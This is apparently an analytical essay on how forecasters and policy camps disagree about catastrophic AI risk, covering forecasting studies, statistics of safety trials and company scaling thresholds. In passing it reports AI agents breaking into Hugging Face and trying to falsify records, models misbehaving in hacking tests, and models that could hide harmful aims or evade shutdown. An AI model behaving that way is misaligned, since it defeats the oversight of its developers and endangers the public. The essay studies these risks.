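Most of the disagreement did not depend on anything participants expected to find out by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues found that participants' longer-term views explained more of it. When asked about a wider set of disasters, including the loss of half the world's population or a collapse in human well-being, the groups gave similar estimates of the total risk over the next thousand years but expected the danger at different times.

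| Period | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median date they gave for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics expected a long delay because they thought some important tasks would still need people, robots would improve slowly and societies might choose not to use the most powerful systems.

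Forecasts for the year 3023 deserve little trust, as many participants said themselves. But the answers make it harder to describe the sceptics as people who think AI is harmless. They also suggest that it might help to have evidence on how long it takes for a new AI ability to give AI systems real power over events. The normal-technology view raises the same question.

The groups also differed in how they reasoned about unfamiliar events. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and argued that humanity would die out only after a long chain of unlikely steps. The concerned group started from the fate of large animals after humans arrived on most continents, and argued that humanity would survive only if a long chain of things went right. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was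 extraordinary.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about which side this reflected badly on. One argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that an argument is weak. Another had earlier suggested that the concerned group relied on theory because it had to explain why the future would differ from the past. The first argument has some force, but it depends on whether a good record in forecasting elections and wars predicts accuracy about AI.

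### Whether anything has answered the question since 2023

By late 2026, no evaluator appeared to have publicly announced all three conclusions that the METR question requires. The closest event was the attack on Hugging Face. The break-in is relevant to acquiring resources, and the agents' attempts to falsify records are less directly relevant to avoiding control. But METR and Redwood's investigation did not establish that the agents could set up lasting copies of themselves and survive a serious attempt to shut them down.

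The wording leaves unclear what counts as evading deactivation. A model might only need to keep several copies running on rented machines, so that another takes over when one is switched off, or it might have to break into well-protected computing centres and hide there, which would be much harder. Rivals who wanted to use this crux would have to agree on one of these meanings before the next incident, because afterwards each side will prefer the one that suits it.

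It is also unclear whether any participant has since changed their views. The institute does not appear to have published a later survey of the 22 people, and it identified them only by aliases, so outsiders can't compare their forecasts with what they have said since. Surveying the same people again would be inexpensive and would show whether what happened in the summer of 2026 changed the sceptics' forecasts as much as they had predicted, and whether the concerned group's fall from 25% to 20% lasted.

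Participants' predictions of how their own forecasts would change may not be reliable. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would change their forecasts very little, yet several lowered their forecasts during the study because of the attention policymakers were giving to AI. Their answers also changed when they spent more time on a question. One question asked what they would estimate the risk to be if, by 2030, AI had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. After about 10 minutes' thought, the concerned group's median answer was 37%. After about an hour, it was 17%, lower than their starting point, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

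### Being wrong about progress

The forecasts from the 2022 tournament that can now be checked show that people can be badly wrong about AI progress and still have no reason, by their own standards, to change their minds about risk. Superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a check in September 2025 found that superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to AI results that had occurred by then.

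This weakens the case for deferring to superforecasters about how fast AI will improve, but it is much weaker evidence that their estimate of extinction risk was wrong. The sceptics in the 2023 study had already said that success in mathematics would barely change their view of the risk. The concerned group could object that someone who has repeatedly underestimated AI should be less confident about everything that depends on its abilities, including whether it could overcome human resistance. That is a reasonable argument for raising the 0.1% estimate, but the olympiad result doesn't show by how much.

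Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. Those who predicted the results of the biology trial expected far more novices to succeed than did. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had been roughly 65% as fast as the scenario described. Slower progress is a reason to predict later dates, but someone who believes that nobody knows how to control very capable AI can accept the delay and remain just as worried about what follows.

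Experts and superforecasters may also now disagree less about timing. In a survey of the institute's expert panel in April and May 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey used a demanding definition, which required AI to outperform a leading professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel consists of different people from the earlier studies, so the result does not show that anyone has changed position. The two groups could also agree on a date and still disagree about what will happen then.

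### A joint statement by two rival camps

In November 2025, members of two rival camps tried to write down what they agreed on. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had worked on *AI 2027*, published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had written the essay *AI as Normal Technology*.

They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until much stronger general AI existed, and that such AI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. They expected models to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks soon, but thought AI might still fail at everyday tasks. They also agreed that researchers did not yet know how to make AI reliably do what people intend, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research.

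The statement narrows the dispute. If both camps expect high benchmark scores, neither will learn much from another one, just as the forecasters learned little from AI's success in mathematics. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether and when the stronger kind of AI will arrive and how quickly it could change the world. Evidence about real work, the pace of AI research and the spread of AI through the economy is more relevant to those questions.

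However, the statement is weak evidence of cross-coalition learning. It describes where the five writers' views overlap, but not whose views changed or why. They may already have agreed on most of these points when they published their separate works seven months earlier. Still, they agreed not only on policies but also on what AI can do and how it might develop, which is part of the theory that rivals need to interpret the same data.

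### How forecasters differ from policy coalitions

The institute chose only 22 participants, all of whom communicated well and were willing to cooperate, and moderators stepped in when discussions became hostile. Members of a policy coalition, by contrast, argue in public, often with money or reputations at stake. If cooperative people barely changed their views after 31 or 80 hours, a hearing or an exchange of reports may well have less effect.

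The superforecasters were also not a coalition in Sabatier's sense. They shared a method and a low estimate of one risk, but there is no sign that they coordinated to influence policy. The study included no group chosen for its concern with discrimination or its opposition to regulation, so it provides almost no evidence of how the present-harms and acceleration coalitions would respond to evidence. It also relied on participants' stated beliefs, which may differ from what they would support if a decision depended on it.

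Discussion may also be a poor substitute for new findings. In other sciences, opponents in an adversarial collaboration often design an experiment and see the result. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scientists who had taken part in such projects whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated, often because the work had refined both theories without supporting one over the other. The AI forecasters discussed questions that mostly won't have answers until 2030, so they had less to learn from.

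Surveys of more ordinary audiences have the opposite problem, because people who attend an event about AI risk may already be worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard University discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. This figure can't be compared directly with the forecasters' figures, because it assumes that nobody slows development and includes outcomes short of extinction.

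Some analysts doubt that probabilities are the right language for this dispute, a view expressed in *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The participants' comments suggest another reason not to focus on the gap between their forecasts. Several sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should prompt the same policy response as a 25% chance. The median sceptic put the chance of AI killing that many people before 2100 at 1%, compared with 32% in the concerned group. A sceptic who reasons this way could support the same precautions as someone in the concerned group, even if neither changed their forecast.

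## Questions about future systems that cannot yet be measured

The sceptics and the concerned forecasters disagreed mainly about AI systems that nobody had built. Policy coalitions have the same difficulty when they argue about catastrophe, because tests, trials and incident records cover only existing systems.

### Questions that science can ask but not answer

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the American nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of this kind, which concern facts and make sense in scientific terms but can't be answered by science.

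His first example was the effect of low doses of radiation. Experiments on mice had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays doubled the natural mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, which is about the yearly dose regulators had accepted for part of the population, should raise the rate by half a percent. But researchers would need about 8 billion mice to detect such a small increase directly with 95% confidence, and 195 million even at 60% confidence.

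Experimenters could use fewer mice by giving larger doses, but they would then have to assume something about how the effect shrinks as the dose falls. Some experiments suggested that low doses did less harm than they would if harm were proportional to dose. Weinberg considered this evidence suggestive but not definitive, because it also relied on extrapolation from high doses. He added that no finite experiment can prove that something is completely harmless.

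Very rare accidents raise a similar problem. Engineers estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at around one in 10 million per reactor per year by listing the ways components might fail and combining the failure rates. Nobody could check the estimate by running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, or prove that the list was complete.

In these examples, getting an answer would cost too much. Weinberg thought other questions were beyond science because people vary too much to predict, as when President Kennedy had to guess what Khrushchev would do during the Cuban missile crisis. Still others are about what is valuable, which no experiment can establish.

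Many disputed questions about AI are unanswered so far but not trans-scientific. With enough money, time and access, researchers could find out whether a model can complete AISI's simulated attack against an active defence, or whether beginners do better in a laboratory with 2026 models than with 2025 models.

A full-scale test of whether a much more capable AI system would take control from people would have to give it a real opportunity to do so, which could itself cause the disaster. Weinberg noted a similar limit in engineering, where a full-scale jet engine can be built and tested before it is sold but a huge dam can't. Whether a system would take control also depends on how particular governments and companies would respond, which is hard to predict for the reason Weinberg gave in the Kennedy example. How much risk people should accept in return for faster medical research is a question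 of value.

Questions that can't be measured now can become measurable later. Weinberg observed that large computers had made it possible to answer some social science questions that would once have taken too many people to work out. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Transformer, in *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), that a number of concerns about AI had been "only theoretical until this year", referring to early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of being tested. Researchers can now study these in existing models, although they still can't observe what a far stronger system would do with them.

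### What a clean record can show

Suppose evaluators give a model n chances to disable its own monitoring, and it never tries. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly take as an upper bound the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation works well with more than about 30 trials.

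| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents before the attack on Hugging Face. With 30,000 agents, a failure rate at the 0.1% bound would mean about 30 failures.

It is easy to read too much into a small sample with no failures. In AISI's hacking exercise, five models completed a combined 44 runs without attacking anyone outside the test. If all five had the same failure rate, that rate could still be almost 7%. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 3% of its runs, so the five models could be just as prone to misbehave as Sol.

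The formula also applies only if the trials resemble the situation people care about. A model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere, however many tests it passes. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, cite the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after nine successful launches. On their own, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%. The tenth launch was also in unusually cold weather, so the earlier ones were a poor guide to it.

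A later AI system may differ from earlier ones in the ability that makes it dangerous. Suppose 3,000 trials without a failure have convinced two people that current models fail at most 0.1% of the time. Both think a much stronger model would fail 10% of the time if this evidence did not apply to it. The first person is 90% sure that the evidence applies, and the second is only 20% sure.

| Clean trials on current models | First person's estimate for the stronger model | Second person's estimate |
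|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1.09% | 8.02% |
| 30,000 | 1.01% | 8.00% |

Running ten times as many trials hardly changes either estimate. The two people would learn much more from evidence about whether stronger models behave like weaker ones.

### Whether evidence carries over to stronger systems

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that evidence from weak AI systems does not carry over to the most important case, the first system strong enough to take control. People can study and correct the mistakes of weaker systems. The first strong enough system will be in a situation that none of its predecessors faced, because it could successfully resist correction. If it has harmful aims, people won't get a second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers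 can't bring back for repairs.

The argument is strongest for systems that can plan. A weak system with harmful aims would gain nothing by revealing them, so it might behave as well as a system with good aims. In that case, observers would learn very little from its good behaviour.

The blogger titotal similarly argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a count of deaths caused by AI so far describes current technology, not the future systems people are worried about.

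Critics can reply that abilities develop gradually and unevenly. Before any system could overpower humanity, weaker systems would probably be able to break into a company or evade their developers for a few days. Such failures would be serious but survivable, and people could learn from them. The Hugging Face attack fits this description.

Anyone who holds that good behaviour by weak systems is no evidence about their successors can't consistently treat the Hugging Face attack as a warning. If weak systems behave well equally often whether or not their successors would be dangerous, they must also misbehave equally often in both cases. Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably answer that misbehaviour refutes the specific assumption that training gives systems the aims their developers intended. But then a long record of good behaviour must support that assumption at least slightly. Weak systems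 would provide some evidence about their successors, and the dispute would be about how much.

### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make a different argument based on the lack of evidence. They object to governments using forecasts of extinction to restrict what people may do, because they think a democratic state should be able to justify restrictions with reasons that its citizens can't reasonably reject. They don't object to people making such forecasts as an academic exercise.

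They consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to losing control of superintelligent AI. Forecasters can learn little from the extinction of animals or the industrial revolution about whether anyone will build such a system or lose control of it. Scientists can estimate the danger from large asteroids, which they have never seen hit the Earth, by combining physics with observations of thousands of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of technology and government. That leaves the forecaster's judgement, and judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

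A good forecasting record can't show who is right either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never gives an answer below 1% and so greatly exaggerates the risk of one-in-a-million events. A judge would need around 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another, to be 95% confident that the first forecaster would score better.

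This is a strong argument against treating 3% or 0.38% as a measurement, but a weaker one for any particular policy. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader who commented on their essay doubted that they could be so confident about this when the risk is so uncertain. The essay also explains at length why forecasters may exaggerate the danger, but leaves aside reasons why they may underestimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor defend this choice by saying that the burden of evidence falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom.

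In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) agrees that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophe but thinks expert judgement may be the best evidence available.

It may be impossible to show in time that either side is wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares would be wrong if people built a system that could take control and it never did, but people would have to risk building one to find out. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late. They also say better evidence could in principle make the forecasts useful, though they don't expect it soon.

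The two sides could partly test whether evidence from weaker models applies to stronger ones. Before a company trains a much stronger model, both sides could use its predecessors to predict how it will behave in specified situations. If predictions of good behaviour held through several large increases in ability, it would be harder to argue that the evidence doesn't apply. Repeated failures would make it harder to argue that ordinary testing is enough. The test would be partial because it couldn't include the final step to a system able to take control.

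### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to choose a policy before anyone resolves these arguments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts guided, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage.

The dilemma is more severe for some risks than for others. Bengio and his colleagues consider the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media and for weaknesses in cybersecurity. For risks from future abilities, they rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They say current systems can't yet cause a lasting loss of human control but are improving in relevant areas. They think progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or speed up dramatically by 2030.

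More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the expert panel, and its members differ on some points. The assessment may therefore be AI's closest equivalent to the climate panel's reports. But the 2026 edition is narrower than the first. It concentrates on emerging risks, which scientists understand least, and no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright or environmental damage in the same way. This focus makes sense for experts who want to help with the most uncertain questions, but it makes the assessment less useful to the present-harms coalition, whose main concerns it now largely leaves to other bodies.

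The assessment by Bengio and his colleagues had a cut-off date of December 2025, so it could not include the attack on Hugging Face. It also doesn't recommend specific policies. Rival coalitions can accept its description of the evidence and still disagree about whether acting early or waiting is more dangerous.

### The argument over evidence-based policy

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that such a standard can prevent governments from getting the evidence they need.

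One argument against relying only on existing evidence is that it is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft fixed the problem after its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, but it never published an account of the cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. They can easily detect when a model insults an ethnic group, but it is harder to find the subtler associations that affect how a model describes people. A policy based only on existing evidence will miss problems that companies have not disclosed or researchers have not studied.

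Casper and colleagues also compare today's demands for more evidence with earlier campaigns by the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They criticise Bommasani and his co-authors because five of them had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose. The website later added a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't make the argument for a high standard of evidence wrong.

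In their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what a company may do, as a ban on a food ingredient does. Process regulation governs how a company works and what it must record, as a rule on nutrition labels does. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to delay a ban, but regard it as a reason to introduce process regulation, such as compulsory registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

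Casper and colleagues consider the cost of registering a model "practically negligible" compared with the risks. That seems fair for filling in a form, though an independent assessment costs much more. Opponents also fear that such rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

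The two sides are now closer than their original articles suggest, because both support measures that produce evidence. In July 2025 Bommasani and a larger group, including Narayanan, urged governments to encourage testing before release, require more public disclosure, monitor harm after release and protect independent researchers from legal action. They also warned that the tobacco industry had used inconclusive studies to delay regulation. The two sides still differ in emphasis over how much evidence should come before a burdensome restriction, and rules for gathering evidence won't settle that for trans-scientific questions.

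The high standard of evidence has also worked against more than one coalition. Casper and colleagues quote the investor Martin Casado, who wants governments to understand the additional risks of AI before changing existing rules. They also quote Jacob Helberg, who opposes action on AI discrimination because he has seen no "massive evidence" of it. People worried about catastrophe and people worried about discrimination could both gain from rules requiring companies to keep and publish records.

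### How the burden of proof decides policy

When the data leave a wide range of reasonable estimates, policy depends on who has to prove their case. Suppose a restriction is worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe is above 2%. After the 2023 study, the median sceptic put the risk at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%. If supporters of the restriction have to prove that the risk is above 2%, the restriction will be rejected because they can't rule out the sceptics' estimate. If AI companies have to prove that the risk is below 2%, the restriction will be adopted because they can't rule out the concerned participants' estimate.

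American nuclear regulators put the burden of proof on the company. Weinberg explains that a licensing board had to find "reasonable assurance" of public health and safety before anyone could build a reactor. California put the burden on supporters of regulation in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on the safety of advanced AI models. He said policy must rest on empirical evidence, and several members of Congress had complained to him that there was little scientific evidence that such models could cause mass casualties.

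A moral argument supports each arrangement. Narayanan and Kapoor want to protect people from losing freedom because of someone else's speculation. The catastrophic-risk coalition can answer that a disaster would be irreversible and would harm people who never agreed to take the risk. More data about AI won't show which consideration should come first.

Weinberg proposed answering every question that science can answer and then taking the remaining factual disputes to a formal hearing, where opponents cross-examine each other. Elected politicians would decide questions of value. He thought people exaggerate less when they expect specific questions. But he discussed the lawyer Harold Green's objection that the public's representatives usually know less than the company applying for permission. That would be a serious problem in hearings about AI, because companies hold much of the relevant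 evidence.

### Splitting the question into measurable parts

Rivals can break a question into steps, as reactor engineers did, to reduce the part that nobody can measure. To take control, an AI system might have to evade its developers' safeguards, obtain computing power and money, pursue a harmful aim and defeat any human response. Evaluators can already test for early forms of the first two.

Suppose one person gives each of the four steps a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and another gives each a 10% chance. The first person's overall estimate is 6.25% and the second's is 0.01%, a difference of a factor of 625. If a test then convinced both that the first step was certain, their estimates would be 12.5% and 0.1%, and the factor would fall to 125. Their estimates would be closer in relative terms, and they would know to discuss the other three steps next.

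Splitting the question into steps has the same weakness as the reactor calculations, because nobody can prove that the list covers every route to disaster. The choice of steps can also favour one side. In the forecasting study, the sceptics counted the steps to disaster, while the concerned group counted the steps to survival. If survival needed four steps, each with a 50% chance, the risk of disaster would be almost 94%. The method works only if the rivals first agree on what the steps lead to, which is part of the theory they dispute.

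### Agreeing beforehand what a result will trigger

Rivals can also agree in advance on what to do if a particular result appears. This may be easier when they disagree about whether it ever will. The median sceptic in the forecasting study put the chance of METR finding self-copying models at 1%. That sceptic could promise a $1 billion response to such a finding at an expected cost of $10 million. Someone who put the chance at 25% would consider the promise valuable.

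AI companies have tried a version of this on their own. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, linked levels of dangerous ability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

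Anthropic replaced much of this system in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that the policy had pushed it to develop filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it activated in May 2025, and that other companies had adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but this mostly did not happen.

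One reason was a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial but found the results ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, but the same evidence gave it only a weak case for asking others to do so, because outsiders wanted proof of danger.

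The other reason was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe. The company therefore separated what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as dropping the pledge to pause.

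Anthropic still says it will delay a highly capable model if the company has a significant lead and can't make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It says it will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has not matched them. But it admits that it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions apply. Whether it must delay now depends partly on facts its competitors keep secret, which may be harder to measure than a model's abilities.

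The policy's history also shows that its triggers can change. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently, at the level it had first considered, did not require stronger safeguards, so it stopped treating that ability as an automatic trigger for them. Yet a similar ability was the strongest shared crux in the forecasting study. Anthropic may have been right to learn from experience, but a rival who had relied on the old trigger would have lost it without any say. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026.

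Even when a threshold is numerical, people can disagree about whether a model meets it. The February policy counts a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–24 pace, into one. METR later put Anthropic's acceleration at 1.3 to 3 times, which could be less or more than a doubling, and it used a more recent period for comparison.

OpenAI's experience with its Critical threshold for hacking was more encouraging. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this threshold. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave this possibility and the Hugging Face attack as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards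 throughout training. OpenAI also slowed Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had crossed the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Two days later, OpenAI released it broadly with stronger protections, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026).

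In this case a pre-set threshold led OpenAI to begin acting before it was certain. This method probably suits hacking better than biology because evaluators can demonstrate an attack on a simulated network in hours without hurting anyone. According to Axios, OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

However, OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged whether Astra had crossed it and decided that the new safeguards were good enough. A member of the catastrophic-risk coalition could object that a model at the highest danger level reached the public within two days of the announcement. Someone in the acceleration coalition could answer that the safeguards made the release reasonable. To judge between them, outsiders would need to know how well the safeguards work. If 3,000 independent attempts to bypass the safeguards all failed, the success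 rate would probably be below 0.1% per attempt. But real attackers learn from their failures, so their attempts aren't independent.

Neither company's thresholds were an agreement between rival coalitions, so these cases can't show whether such an agreement would last. Rivals who wanted one would have to specify the test, who will judge the result and how the rule can be changed. They would also have to decide what happens if the result is ambiguous, as it was in biology. One side would want safeguards to apply until someone shows that the model is safe, and the other would want none until someone shows that it is dangerous. They may find it easier to compromise before the test, when neither knows which side the result will favour.
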